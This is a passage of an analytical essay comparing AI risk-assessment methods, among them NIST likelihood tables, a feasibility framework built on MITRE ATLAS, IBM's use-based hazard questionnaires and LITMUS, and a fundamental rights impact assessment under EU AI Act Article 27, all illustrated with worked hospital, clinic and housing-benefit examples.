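High likelihood and High impact make a High risk. If the hospital adds a second login step and the likelihood of harm drops to Low, the overall likelihood and the risk both fall to Moderate.

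In the second table, the risk is never higher than the impact. A threat with Low impact is rated Low risk even if it is almost certain to occur. NIST addresses frequent small harms separately, by warning that a risk that materialises repeatedly can do more damage in total than its rating suggests. Some changes in likelihood also have no effect on the rating. With a Moderate impact, the top three likelihood levels all give a Moderate risk, so the second login step would not have changed the result.

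The first table is harder to justify. An attack causes harm only if somebody initiates it and it succeeds, so the probability of both cannot exceed the smaller of the two probabilities. Yet the table combines Very High and Moderate into High. The guide assigns 21 to 79 to Moderate and 96 to 100 to Very High. Read as percentages, these multiply to at most 79 per cent, which is still Moderate. NIST says that its likelihoods are scores assigned by judgement, not statistical quantities, so this reading is stricter than NIST intends.

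The table can overstate the likelihood of harm from a single attempt and understate it for repeated attempts. If one fraudulent email arrives each week and each has a 1 per cent chance of causing harm, the chance of at least one harmful email in a year is 1 − 0.99⁵², or about 41 per cent. That falls in the Moderate range, but the table gives only Low because 1 per cent counts as Very Low. The guide does allow assessors to consider frequency when an event is almost certain to occur.

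Organisations may also use another rule instead of the table. NIST suggests the higher of the two likelihoods, the lower, either one alone, or a weighted average, and tells organisations to state which rule they use. In the phishing example, the higher value gives a High risk and the lower gives a Moderate one. Choosing the lower value therefore lowers the risk rating as much as installing the second login step would, but does not make the hospital safer.

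### Applicability after the gate

The guide also has a graded measure that resembles applicability. *Predisposing conditions* are facts about an organisation that make harm from a threat more or less likely, such as a building in a hurricane zone or a computer with no network connection. Assessors rate how pervasive each condition is, from Very Low if it applies to few of the organisation's systems to Very High if it applies to all of them. As in the hospital example, this is a share, but of systems instead of messages, so the appointment assistant counts as one system whether it handles 100 messages a year or 100,000.

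The assessor considers pervasiveness when judging how likely an attack is to cause harm, but NIST gives no formula for this. It is not a separate input to the final calculation. NIST says pervasiveness is meant to help decide at which level of the organisation to respond.

As a result, the same fact can affect either the relevance rating or the likelihood. Flooding is N/A for a site outside the flood plain, while being in a flood-prone region is a predisposing condition that raises likelihood. A computer's lack of a network connection could make a network attack N/A or only lower the likelihood of harm.

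This choice can lead two assessors who agree on every fact to different results. Suppose both believe that no adversary is interested in a particular attack, which would certainly succeed and be catastrophic if attempted. One enters this belief as N/A, which ends the assessment of that attack and leaves the row blank. The other enters it as a Very Low likelihood of initiation, which combines with a Very High likelihood of harm to give a Low overall likelihood. A Low likelihood and a Very High impact give a Moderate risk.

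A later step in the guide handles exclusions more carefully. If the assessor finds no weakness or predisposing condition for a threat, the organisation can move the threat to the end of the table or to a separate table and track it for later assessments. A threat excluded at the relevance gate also keeps its first six columns, but the template has no column for the reason. Organisations can change the templates, so they could add the reason for each N/A and the change that would reverse it, such as connecting an isolated computer to a network.

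### Feasibility from a project's files

Huang and colleagues' 2026 framework for AI projects starts from the defences. An assessor looks in a project's files for evidence of protections, and a program works out which attacks are still feasible despite them. The attacks come from MITRE ATLAS, a regularly updated catalogue of techniques that adversaries use against AI systems, which links techniques to mitigations.

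The assessor begins with *controls*, individual protections such as access control, limits on the number of requests, or an inventory of software components. The full scheme has 62 controls, each with a place to look for evidence and four written levels, scored 0 to 3. For request limits, 0 means no limit, 1 a fixed limit, 2 a separate limit for each customer, and 3 a limit that adapts to use. If the relevant file is missing, the control scores 0.

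The program then works out the strength of each mitigation from its controls. It finds the lowest score among the mandatory controls and the highest score among those that can substitute for one another, and the mitigation gets the lower of these two scores. For example, if the mandatory controls score 3 and 1 and the substitutes score 0 and 2, the mitigation's strength is 1.

For every technique, Huang and colleagues divide the mitigations into *core* ones, which block the main mechanism of the attack, and *optional* ones, which add further protection. The program reads the following table from the top and stops at the first row that fits:

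| Feasibility | Condition |
|---|---|
| 3 | At least one core mitigation has strength 0 |
| 2 | At least one core mitigation has strength 1, or an optional one has 0 |
| 1 | At least one core mitigation has strength 2, or an optional one has 1 |
| 0 | All core mitigations have strength 3, and all optional ones at least 2 |

The researchers consider access control and request limits natural core mitigations against attacks that abuse or copy a model through its public interface. Suppose each mitigation depends on a single control. KServe, a platform for running AI models, scored 2 for access control and 1 for request limits, so such an attack would have feasibility 2. vLLM, which runs language models, scored 1 for access control and 0 for request limits, so the feasibility would be 3. Improving vLLM's access control would not lower the feasibility, because one absent core mitigation, in this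 case request limits, is enough for the highest level.

The researchers also used a solver to search all possible scores for logical faults, and it found none in 302 checks. The checks confirmed, for instance, that every set of scores produces a level and that strengthening a control never makes an attack more feasible. These proofs show that the program follows its rules, but not that the rules are right, since a consistent program can still treat the wrong mitigation as core.

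### Results from five projects

Huang and colleagues tested the framework on five public open-source projects, each frozen at one version. Only 15 of the 62 controls were of a kind that public files could show, and these allowed the program to rate 54 techniques. The researchers then recalculated the results as if each project had raised up to eight of the 15 controls to the highest level:

| Project | Purpose | Techniques at feasibility 3, before and after | Techniques at feasibility 0, before and after |
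|---|---|---|---|
| KServe | Running AI models | 19, 19 | 2, 9 |
| vLLM | Running language models | 25, 25 | 0, 9 |
| TorchServe | Running models built with PyTorch | 30, 25 | 0, 9 |
| Ultralytics | Image recognition | 42, 38 | 0, 9 |
| cassava-example | Demonstration that classifies cassava leaves | 54, 43 | 0, 9 |

All five projects improved, but many techniques stayed at the highest level because their core mitigations depended on controls outside the package. An index that multiplies feasibility by impact and adds up the results fell by 7 to 18 per cent. The index has the usual weakness of multiplied ordinal scores, and the researchers present it only as a rough summary.

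The researchers also modified copies of KServe and vLLM, adding an automatic inventory of software components and an automatic security scan of the code. In each copy, one technique out of 54 moved from feasibility 1 to 0, and nothing else changed level. So the ratings respond to actual engineering work, but only slightly. The researchers did not test whether attacks rated 3 succeed more often than attacks rated 0, so the study does not show whether the ratings are accurate.

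The scores also depend on who reads the files. A second assessor scored the 15 controls for KServe and vLLM, and the two assessors agreed exactly on 18 of the 30 scores. All but one of the other 12 differed by a single level, so Huang and colleagues conclude that such disagreements are unlikely to dominate the results. However, in seven of the 12, one assessor gave 0 and the other did not. These disagreements matter most, because a 0 can remove a core mitigation and push feasibility to 3. The calculation is deterministic, as the framework's title indicates, but it uses scores that can vary between assessors.

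The mapping from controls to mitigations matters even more. When the researchers made every control mandatory, all 54 techniques had a feasibility rating of 3 in all five projects, before and after the improvements. They recommend first trying any set of rules on a few representative projects to check that the results differ between projects.

### How much applicability and likelihood it covers

Feasibility is closest to the second likelihood in the phishing example, the chance that an attack succeeds once somebody tries it, but Huang and colleagues say it is neither a probability nor a forecast. They do not estimate whether anyone will try. They assume that the attacker already has a suitable position (as a component supplier, a user of the public interface or an insider with data access) and can make as many attempts as they like.

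The framework also leaves most of applicability unassessed. The researchers note that a real deployment may expose only some of the three positions, but they calculate feasibility as if the position an attack needs were available. In terms of the hospital formula, the framework provides some information about *p* but assumes that the hazard applies.

The test did filter techniques, but by a different criterion from NIST's. It included a technique only if at least one of its mitigations depended on one of the 15 visible controls. It therefore assessed all five projects against the same 54 techniques, whether they ran language models or recognised objects in images. It excluded any technique whose mitigations leave no trace in public files, however well that technique applied to a project.

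Applicability caused a further problem with Ultralytics. The assessor marked five of its controls "not applicable", including all four that protect a public interface, presumably because the project is a library that people build into their own software. The researchers do not explain how the program treated these entries, but it probably treated them as missing controls. Ultralytics did at least as well as TorchServe on each of the ten controls scored for both projects, yet it had 42 techniques at feasibility 3 against TorchServe's 30. Stronger controls never raise feasibility, so this could not have happened if "not applicable" had counted as full protection. If the program did treat the five controls as missing, Ultralytics received high ratings for attacks on an interface that the assessor had judged it not to have.

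Marking a threat "not applicable" removes a hazard from the assessment, but marking a protection "not applicable" can make a hazard look worse. This happens unless the program also removes the attacks the protection would have helped against.

### A range for disputed severity

The framework requires the system's owner to provide or approve an impact level for each technique, because a project's files cannot show how much harm an attack would do. The level rates severity from 0 for negligible harm to 3 for severe harm, such as a prolonged outage, assuming that the attack has succeeded in a stated setting.

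When stakeholders disagree, Huang and colleagues recommend recording the lowest and highest levels and reporting the highest to decision-makers. The assessor can then repeat the analysis with the lowest level to see whether the conclusions change.

Suppose the hospital assesses two attacks. The first exposes patients' messages and has feasibility 2. Managers rate its impact 1, and patients rate it 3. The second slows the assistant down and has feasibility 3, and everyone rates its impact 1. If the hospital multiplies feasibility by impact, as the summary index does, the slowdown scores 3. The exposure scores 6 and ranks first in the main report, which uses the highest impact rating, but scores 2 and ranks second in the repeat analysis, which uses the lowest. The order depends on the disagreement about the exposure's severity, so the hospital doesn't need better evidence about the slowdown's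 impact.

A range is more informative than a single rating, but it is the same whether nine people out of ten chose 3 or only one did, and it does not show which group gave which rating. The hospital could record each group's ratings separately. The owner's role is a more serious weakness, because an owner who never asks the patients will record a range of 1 to 1, which looks like agreement.

The rule also remains untested. The researchers could not tell from public files how anyone used the software, so they set impact to 2 for every technique in every project. This was a sensible way to isolate changes in feasibility, but it left the experiments with no disputed ratings.

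NIST's impact template also has a column for the maximum, but this is the maximum across different kinds of harm to an asset, such as financial loss or injury. The guide also permits an organisation to report a separate risk for each kind of harm. An organisation could then record a range of opinions for each kind.

### What the gate and the files leave out

The two methods treat missing evidence in opposite ways. With the relevance scale, a threat that no credible source has described tends to drop out, which saves effort but risks overlooking a new threat. The framework counts a protection as absent if nobody can find it, which is safer but can make attacks look more feasible than they are. For example, the cassava project scored 0 on every control, so all 54 techniques had the highest feasibility, whether or not anybody runs the demonstration where an attacker could reach it.

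Evidence from files is easier to audit because anyone who doubts a score can open the same version of the same file, whereas someone who doubts an N/A may have no recorded reason to check. However, the files describe the software, not how it is used. Suppose two hospitals install the same version of vLLM. One keeps it on an internal network behind its own login system, and the other opens it to the internet with the default settings. Both get the same feasibility ratings because the public files are identical.

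Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their test probably overstates feasibility, because organisations keep many of their protections outside public files. The test can also understate feasibility, because the researchers accepted introductory pages and other documentation as evidence of access control and request limits. These documents may describe a feature that a particular hospital has never switched on.

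An organisation that assesses its own system can do better because the full framework also accepts login settings, monitoring configurations and other files from the running system. These files would distinguish the two hospitals' networks. They would not show whether patients use the assistant only to move appointments or also to describe chest pain, and the applicable hazards partly depend on this.

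## Deciding which hazards apply from the system's use

A project's files can show that a chatbot has access to a database, but not what people use the chatbot for. *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses*, by Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues at IBM Research (2025), starts with how a system is used. The paper is for organisations that acquire a *foundation model*, a general model that can serve many purposes, and build something with it.

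Before foundation models, a company usually trained a separate model for each problem, such as deciding whether to approve a loan, so assessing the model also meant assessing its use. Today the same model may summarise contracts in one office and suggest plot twists in another. Researchers have compiled long lists of AI hazards and built benchmarks that measure how prone a model is to some of them, but Piorkowski and colleagues found little guidance on which hazards matter for a particular use. They argue that which hazards matter depends mainly on the use itself.

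Their example is *hallucination*, a model's tendency to invent facts. If the model summarises web search results, an invented fact can mislead readers. If a writer uses the same model to brainstorm ideas for a story, an invention may be harmless or even welcome. The model may invent just as much in both cases, but only the readers of the search summary rely on the output being true. The hazard requires that reliance, so the two uses differ in the hazard's applicability.

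The hazard can still apply during brainstorming. A novelist who asks for plots based on a real poisoning trial may also ask when the trial took place, and it applies to that answer. Piorkowski and colleagues also compare summarising a film review for personal use with summarising a legal contract. The hazard applies to both because both readers want an accurate summary, and the two uses differ mainly in severity.

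### From a described use to a list of hazards

The proposed framework is a set of questionnaires. *AI Risk Atlas* (2025) describes IBM's catalogue of hazards, from which the research team took five: hallucination, toxic output, prompt injection (input that manipulates a model into unintended behaviour), restrictions on how a buyer may use the model, and personal information in data. A panel of five AI risk researchers, including one of the paper's authors, then listed fourteen conditions under which these hazards might arise, between one and five per hazard. The research team turned these conditions into questions.

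The paper works through three of the hazards for a chatbot that answers questions in the visitor centre of a tourist attraction. Before anyone chooses a model, the project owner describes the problem, the users, the people affected, the model's role in any larger system and the input data. These answers do not put any hazard on the list, but reviewers will need them later. The following answers do:

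| Hazard | Who answers, and when | Answers that put the hazard on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Project owner, when defining the use | People supply input, and malicious outsiders could send input and see the output |
| Toxic output | Data scientist, when acquiring the model | The training data contained toxic content that nobody removed, or the documentation does not mention any screening |
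| Use restrictions | Data scientist, when building the system | The model's terms do not permit this use |

Visitors type their own questions and read the replies, and some may be malicious, so prompt injection goes on the list of hazards. If the model's documentation does not mention toxic content, Piorkowski and colleagues would list that too, because there is no evidence against it. They let each organisation set the final rule on missing evidence.

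The result is a list of "potential risks". Reviewers still have to estimate the likelihood and severity of each one before deciding whether it is "relevant", whereas NIST's relevance rating comes before the likelihood estimate. The questionnaires are closer to a test of applicability. Piorkowski and colleagues treat the reviewers' final decision as out of scope.

The paper quotes two of the panel's five conditions for hallucination. One is that falsehoods remained in the training data, and the other is that the input includes content written by people, which could instruct the model to produce falsehoods. A brainstorming tool can meet these conditions as easily as a search summariser, so the questionnaires could list hallucination for both tools. A reviewer would then have to read the project description and notice that nobody will rely on the brainstormed ideas.

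The questions can also miss a hazard. Suppose a hospital gives its staff an assistant that reads referral letters sent by email. A letter could contain hidden instructions for the assistant. But no outsider uses the assistant or sees its output, so a project owner who takes the questions literally would answer no and leave prompt injection off the list. The framework also leaves out hazards that do not arise from a part of the system, such as effects on jobs and the environment. Piorkowski and colleagues advise using it alongside methods that cover these.

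### Testing the match between uses and hazards

Piorkowski and colleagues did not try the questionnaires on real project teams, so nobody knows how many hazards the questionnaires miss or whether two project owners would arrive at the same list. The nearest test is of an automated method, also developed at IBM Research, which Tirupathi, Daly and colleagues (2026) describe in *LITMUS*. Their program takes a description of a use and one hazard, and starts with the claim that the hazard is a risk in that use. It breaks this claim into smaller ones about parts of the use and searches the web for evidence. If more than half of the smaller claims have support, it treats the hazard as applicable.

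For cases where a hazard did apply, the researchers took 200 examples from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI. A language model rewrote each incident as a use in which nothing had gone wrong yet. No database records hazards that do not apply, so ChatGPT wrote 120 pairs of uses and unrelated hazards. One pair combined discrimination with a lane-change system that responds only to sensor readings. The researchers tested every pair with two wordings, and compared their program with GPT-OSS-120B, a language model that they asked directly:

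| Method | Wording of the claim | Applicable hazards missed, out of 200 | Inapplicable hazards flagged, out of 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LITMUS | "is a risk" | 4 | 33 |
| LITMUS | "is not a risk" | 23 | 11 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | "is a risk" | 1 | 32 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | "is not a risk" | 0 | 55 |

With the negative wording, LITMUS misses almost six times as many applicable hazards, although its total number of errors hardly changes, from 37 to 34. Tirupathi and colleagues conclude that LITMUS is not sensitive to the wording, but missing a hazard is the worse kind of error for an applicability gate, because a superfluous hazard only adds some work. The language model missed almost nothing, but it flagged many hazards that did not apply. Only a third of the 75 citations the researchers checked had a correct title.

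Real projects are probably harder to judge than these test cases. The inapplicable hazards were chosen to be unrelated to the uses, and the applicable ones had already caused public incidents, which a web search may find. It is less clear which hazards apply to brainstorming with a language model, and Tirupathi and colleagues accept that two equally informed experts can disagree about whether a hazard applies.

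The property company Zillow closed its home-buying business after inaccurate price predictions. When the program LITMUS received an anonymous description of a model that forecasts house prices, it mistakenly rejected the hazard of insufficient capability after finding research on highly accurate models. That research is evidence about the hazard's likelihood, but the hazard applies whenever somebody relies on a predicted price, even if the predictions are usually good.

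LITMUS also treats a lack of evidence as evidence against a hazard, the opposite of the questionnaires' rule for toxic output. It can therefore reject hazards that researchers have seldom studied, such as those from interactions between several AI systems. *Atlas of AI Risks* (2025) reports a similar problem with a language model that rated the risk of 138 uses. The model disagreed with human experts on 14 of them, and in all 14 it rated the risk as low where the experts found too little information to assign a rating.

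### A fixed list checked throughout development

An older approach starts from a list of hazards and checks it repeatedly as the project develops. In *AI Hazard Management* (2023), Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues at Siemens and the Technical University of Munich list 24 root causes of AI risks, which they call hazards, such as incorrect data labels and a lack of robustness. They assign each hazard to one or more project stages: scoping, data preparation, modelling, deployment and monitoring.

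At each stage, domain experts and data scientists review the hazards for that stage and remove those that do not apply. They must give a written reason for keeping or removing each one. For each remaining hazard, the team chooses how to assess it and sets a limit on what is acceptable, then tries to fix whatever exceeds the limit.

Schnitzer and colleagues applied this to a neural network that looks for certain electrical faults in a power grid. The faults are hard to detect and can start wildfires. The network reads measurements of voltage and current and alerts a human operator. The researchers simulated the process by interviewing the project's lead data scientist and domain expert in three sessions, four hours in total. They report the results for four hazards:

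| Hazard | Stage | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory bias in the data | Data preparation | Removed, because the data consist only of voltage and current |
| Lack of robustness | Modelling | Kept for noisy measurements, but deliberate manipulation set aside as extremely unlikely |
| Too little transparency for users | Scoping, deployment and monitoring | Kept, because a decision could shut down the grid |
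| Data drift, in which new data come to differ from the training data | Monitoring | Kept, because conditions differ between grids and the climate changes |

As with NIST's N/A, the same filtering step removed bias as inapplicable and set aside part of the manipulation hazard as unlikely. But here the written reasons show what could undermine each decision. A new source of data could make bias applicable, and an easier way into the system could make manipulation more likely.

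The decision about bias may be wrong even without new data. Voltage readings do not identify anyone, but the grid serves particular neighbourhoods. If most training data came from newer power lines, the network might miss more faults in districts with older ones, leaving residents there less protected. Schnitzer and colleagues recognise that performance may differ between locations, but they treat this as data drift. They assign discriminatory bias only to data preparation, so it is not among the seven hazards on the monitoring list. A team that installed the network in another district would consider bias again only if it returned to the data preparation stage.

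The paper concludes that the case showed the framework was effective, but the interview is weak evidence for this. It showed that people who know a project can go through the list and give reasons. The testing and retraining steps were hypothetical, and the researchers did not measure whether the network became safer.

### Stating the operating conditions first

The first hazard on Schnitzer and colleagues' list is an inadequate *operational design domain*, meaning a poor description of the conditions in which a system is supposed to work. The concept comes from automated driving, where a car that is safe on a highway in clear weather may be unsafe on city streets or in snow. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) extends it to AI in general. The security company Trail of Bits published the paper, and a preprint appeared in 2026.

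Khlaaf describes a system's domain under five headings: the field of application, the people involved, the part of the system concerned (called the *vector*), protected characteristics such as race or age, and assets. Assessors go through combinations of these and record the hazards that each one suggests. One of Khlaaf's examples concerns an image classifier for skin cancer:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
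| Source | System design, model training |
| Hazard | The training data do not properly represent some groups |
| Trigger | Somebody uses the classifier on non-white skin |
| Field of application | Human health |
| People | End user |
| Vector | Training data |
| Protected characteristic | Race |
| Asset | Data |
| Possible effect | The classifier misses a cancer or labels it benign |
| Risk index | 2B |

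The 2 in the risk index stands for Critical, the second-highest of four severity levels, which includes discrimination that may lead to physical harm. The B stands for Probable, the second-highest of five frequency levels. Khlaaf does not explain the choice of B, because estimating likelihood is outside the paper's scope. The template also has columns for remedies and for the risk index after remedies take effect, but both are empty in the example.

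Suppose a clinic uses this classifier on 1,000 patients a year, 200 of whom have non-white skin. The hazard then applies to a fifth of the patients. The trigger field identifies these patients, but the form has no field for their number, so a reader cannot tell whether Probable refers to errors among the 200 or among all 1,000. This ambiguity leads to double counting. The clinic could fix it by adding the fraction of patients the hazard applies to in the trigger field.

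The clinic could also restrict the domain to patients with white skin, which would remove the hazard from the form. But stating a domain settles applicability only if the system stays within it, and a busy doctor might still use the classifier on everyone. The clinic would have to list use outside the domain as a separate hazard, find a way to prevent it, and offer the other 200 patients an equally good examination.

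Khlaaf's form also uses "not applicable" in a more limited way. In another example, a coding error makes a self-driving car accelerate, and the entry for protected characteristic is "N/A". The hazard keeps its row in the assessment, and "N/A" means only that this one heading is not involved. Khlaaf requires assessors to consider every heading, even if they see no risk there.

### Models without a fixed use

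Developers of general-purpose models cannot describe such a domain in advance. Relins and Birks point out in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026) that a police force can give a language model a new task just by writing a new instruction. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al., 2025) notes that people often use these models for tasks nobody anticipated. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) calls the safe operating range of such a system "far from intuitive".

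More information about customers would not fully solve the developer's problem. Suppose 1,000 organisations use a model and ten of them let it open medical records. The hazard of disclosing a medical record may apply to every conversation at those ten organisations and to none at the other 990. The developer could report an average of up to 1 per cent, but this would be wrong for all 1,000 organisations, and it would change as soon as another one let the model open medical records.

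The developer can still provide evidence about the model itself, such as how often it invents facts in a standard test. Piorkowski and colleagues suggest that buyers reuse such findings when they give the same model a new use. In the hospital formula, this evidence helps to estimate the likelihood *p*, while the applicability *a* depends on the use. But *p* can change after the developer's tests. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that new tools or instructions can change what a deployed system can do, and argues that the system must therefore be evaluated as it is actually deployed.

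When a system's use stays the same, it is reasonable to let the *deployer*, the organisation that puts the model to use, decide which hazards apply. Khlaaf asks for a separate assessment of each intended use, as in aviation, where authorities certify a particular aircraft design and have no general procedure for "generic" vehicles. Khlaaf thinks insisting on evaluating a general model for every conceivable task first would be unproductive. The deployer is also better placed to judge, since the clinic knows its patients and the visitor centre knows where its chatbot will stand.

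### When the use changes

Users can change a system's use without telling the deployer. The hospital in the earlier example built its assistant for appointments, but some patients write to it about chest pain. Suppose the hospital sampled 300 messages and found none that mentioned urgent symptoms. By the earlier rule of thumb, there could still be up to about 1,000 such messages a year, which is too many to mark the hazard "not applicable".

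People can also find a new use for a system's output. Relins and Birks give the example of an AI summary of a police incident report, which seems like a minor administrative convenience until a supervisor uses it to decide whether to escalate a concern about somebody's safety. If the summary leaves out a threat, the person at risk may not get help. The software hasn't changed, and the team that assessed it may not know about this use.

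Deployers notice some changes because they make them. Tirupathi and colleagues suggest that a future version of LITMUS could compare the old and new descriptions of a use and, if they are similar, update the list of hazards without repeating the whole analysis. This would save time, but similar descriptions can involve very different hazards. Adding "and the borrower's file" to the description of the student-loan chatbot changes only a few words but introduces the disclosure hazard. Reopening the assessment after specific events, such as the addition of a new data source or user group, would be safer. A new version of the model should also reopen it because, as Relins and Birks point out, any analysis of bias describes only one version.

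Another option is to prevent the use from changing. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) considers AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions themselves. Traditional risk assessment requires a full description of an activity before it begins, which is impossible for an agent with a broad remit. Organisations usually respond by restricting the agent's actions to those a traditional assessment can cover. This restores a clear boundary but limits agents to narrow, procedural tasks. Many broader agents never get past the experimental phase because assessors will not approve them. The paper also considers treating an agent like an apprentice, who earns trust through a record of good work, but notes that an organisation cannot hold an AI system accountable as it could an apprentice.

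Relins and Birks are sceptical of restrictions, arguing that a tool built on a general-purpose model remains general-purpose "however narrow its packaged task appears", because the tool inherits the model's weaknesses. This is a strong argument about likelihood, since a police tool that only summarises reports can still invent or omit details. It is less convincing about applicability, since a tool with no connection to the criminal records database, like the student-loan chatbot without files, has no records to disclose.

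They recommend using purpose-built tools where feasible, and pausing the operational use of general-purpose models in policing until researchers can evaluate them for specific police tasks. Better restrictions would not remove the need for these evaluations. A police force could correctly list every hazard that applies to its summarising tool and still not know how often the tool leaves out a threat.

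## Mantelero's rights assessment: probability and exposure as separate ratings

A list of applicable hazards does not show how many people each hazard could reach. Alessandro Mantelero, a law professor at the Polytechnic University of Turin, has developed a *fundamental rights impact assessment* that rates this separately. It examines how an AI system could harm rights such as privacy, health and protection from discrimination. *Model FRIA* (Mantelero, Guzmán and colleagues, 2025), a guide for Catalonia's privacy regulator, sets out the method. The regulator, the Catalan Data Protection Authority (2025), lists the Catalan government and the Croatian and Basque data protection authorities among the method's adopters.

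### The duty in Article 27

Article 27 of the European Union's AI Act requires some deployers of high-risk AI systems, chiefly public bodies and private organisations that provide public services, to assess the systems' effects on fundamental rights. It applies to systems listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers areas such as education, the management of workers and access to welfare. The obligations for these systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments now in force, postponed them to 2 December 2027 (*EU AI Act Update*, by the law firm Orrick, 2026).

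A deployer must describe how it will use the system, over what period and how often. It must also identify the groups of people likely to be affected, the specific risks of harm to them, and the measures it will take against those risks. An assessor needs these facts for the ratings. The period and frequency of use provide a denominator for likelihood, which the Australian percentages lacked, and the list of groups is the starting point for exposure. But Article 27 contains no method for turning the facts into a level of risk. In its 2025 Omnibus proposal, the European Commission said it was preparing guidelines with a template for the assessment.

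Many deployers already have to do a data protection impact assessment under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). That assessment should cover risks to people's rights, but Mantelero and colleagues say that organisations often do this part badly. The Omnibus lets deployers refer to the data protection assessment in their Article 27 assessment. EDRi, a digital rights network, worries in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that this could become a shortcut that narrows the Article 27 assessment to data protection. For a system that decides on welfare claims, a deployer might then check who can read the claimants' files but not whether the system refuses some groups more often than others.

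Mantelero and colleagues suggest that if deployers neglect Article 27, or the responsible authorities fail to enforce it, data protection authorities could use the GDPR to demand an assessment of rights wherever a system uses personal data. The GDPR already applies, so data protection authorities would not have to wait until December 2027.

### Before the ratings

The assessment has three phases. The assessor first describes the system and its setting and identifies the rights and people it could affect, then rates the harm to each right, and finally chooses measures, carries them out and monitors the result. The assessor repeats the cycle when the technology or its setting changes.

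In the first phase, the assessor looks for hazards from three sources. The first is the system itself, for instance when the training data for a welfare system under-represent certain groups. The second is the equipment around it. Even a good AI tool for detecting cancer in medical images may miss tumours because the scanner produces poor images, which threatens the right to health. The third is the context. The researchers give the example of AI video surveillance, which may be proportionate in a high-crime area and inappropriate elsewhere.

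The first phase also contains an applicability gate, which excludes cases where there is clearly no risk to the people concerned. The assessor applies it after describing the system and its use, so someone else should be able to check the exclusion against that description. A checklist could not replace this work because possible uses and settings vary too much. Mantelero and colleagues provide a list of questions but expect assessors to add their own, and say that a layperson cannot carry out the assessment.

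### From four ratings to one level

For each right that passes the gate, the assessor makes four ratings and combines them in pairs. The method's names overlap confusingly with the terms used so far, because its "likelihood" already includes exposure:

| Name in the method | Meaning | Term used here |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | How probable the harm is | Likelihood |
| Exposure | The share of people who could be affected | Exposure |
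| Likelihood | Probability combined with exposure | Impact estimate |
| Gravity | How serious the harm is | Part of severity |
| Effort | How hard it is to overcome the harm | Part of severity |
| Severity | Gravity combined with effort | Severity |
| Overall level | Likelihood combined with severity | Priority |

Suppose a city uses an AI system to decide on housing benefit for 10,000 claimants. The system's training data include few people with irregular work, and 200 of the claimants do such work. The tables below cover one right, protection from discrimination. The city, its ratings and the table cells are fictional. The tables follow the order of the steps in Mantelero's method but don't reproduce the scales or cells of the Catalan guide.

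The assessor expects the system to wrongly refuse a quarter of the 200 within a year, and rates likelihood High. Exposure is Low, because the 200 are only 2 per cent of claimants. The first table combines the two, with likelihood down the side and exposure across the top:

| Likelihood | Low exposure | Medium exposure | High exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| Medium | Low | Medium | High |
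| High | Medium | High | High |

The impact estimate is Medium. The assessor then turns to severity. Somebody who loses the benefit may be unable to pay the rent, so gravity is High. An appeal can restore the benefit, but it takes months and usually requires a lawyer, so the effort is Medium. The second table has gravity down the side and effort across the top:

| Gravity | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
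|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| Medium | Medium | Medium | High |
| High | Medium | High | High |

Severity is High. The last table combines the impact estimate, down the side, with severity, across the top:

| Impact estimate | Low severity | Medium severity | High severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| Medium | Low | Medium | High |
| High | Medium | High | High |

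The threat to protection from discrimination therefore has High priority. If the assessor repeated the double-counting mistake from the hospital example and rated likelihood Low because the 50 people wrongly refused are only 0.5 per cent of all claimants, the priority would drop to Medium.

The city now considers two measures. A caseworker could check every refusal in the group before it takes effect, which would lower the likelihood. Or the city could provide a free adviser and decide appeals within a week, which would lower the effort:

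| Measures | Likelihood | Impact estimate | Effort | Severity | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | High | Medium | Medium | High | High |
| Caseworker | Low | Low | Medium | High | Medium |
| Quick appeals | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Both | Low | Low | Low | Medium | Low |

Either measure alone lowers the priority to Medium, but they affect claimants differently. A caseworker prevents most of the wrong refusals, while with quick appeals about 50 people a year are still wrongly refused and have to contest the decision. This difference appears in the separate ratings but not in the priority.

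Mantelero and colleagues want ratings before and after the measures so that a deployer can show that it has reduced the risk. The second set is only a forecast until somebody monitors the system. The city could have caseworkers record how many refusals they reverse, and have a second person review some of the refusals they let stand. The first phase covers existing controls, so if caseworkers checked refusals before the project, the first set of ratings should include those checks and the city cannot count them as an improvement.

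The working group behind the guide tested the method in five real cases from education, worker management, healthcare and welfare, according to the Catalan Data Protection Authority. The project's summary on the Polytechnic University of Turin's *FRIA model* (2025) page concludes that people with the appropriate background can complete a first round of assessment, mitigation and reassessment "with limited effort". This responds to a common complaint about the AI Act, which is the work it creates. However, the claim comes from the method's developers, and it does not show that two teams would choose the same levels or that the rights rated High are the ones people later lose.

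### Exposure and applicability

As with the student-loan chatbot, a count of people can differ from a count of operations. Suppose claimants with irregular work must renew their claims every month, and everybody else claims once a year. The hazard then applies to about 20 per cent of the claims but 2 per cent of the claimants.

If the city bought a separate system just for the monthly renewals, the hazard would apply to every claim the system handled but would still reach the same 200 people. An assessor who took "few people" to mean "hardly applicable" would dismiss a hazard that is present whenever the system runs.

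A hazard can also have low applicability but high exposure. The city might use the system once a year to recalculate everybody's benefit. A hazard confined to this one operation among thousands has very low applicability by number of operations, but one mistake in the formula could affect all 10,000 claimants.

Exposure also depends on whom the assessor includes in the total. The 200 claimants are 2 per cent of all claimants in the city but 100 per cent of those the separate system serves. Buying that system would not change anybody's chance of losing the benefit, but it could move the exposure rating from Low to High. The assessor should therefore state the population alongside the rating, as in "2 per cent of housing benefit claimants".

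Exposure is rated by the share of people affected, so the same rating can cover very different numbers of people. In a national system with ten million claimants, 2 per cent is 200,000 people, and exposure is still rated Low, as in the city. In a village with 250 claimants, 200 people would be 80 per cent. Recording the number beside the share would help a reader see the scale of the harm.

### Tables instead of multiplication

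A table avoids the faults of arithmetic on ordinal scales because it doesn't require assuming that High is three times Low. Whoever draws up the table has to decide what each pair of ratings should mean, and others can dispute a particular cell.

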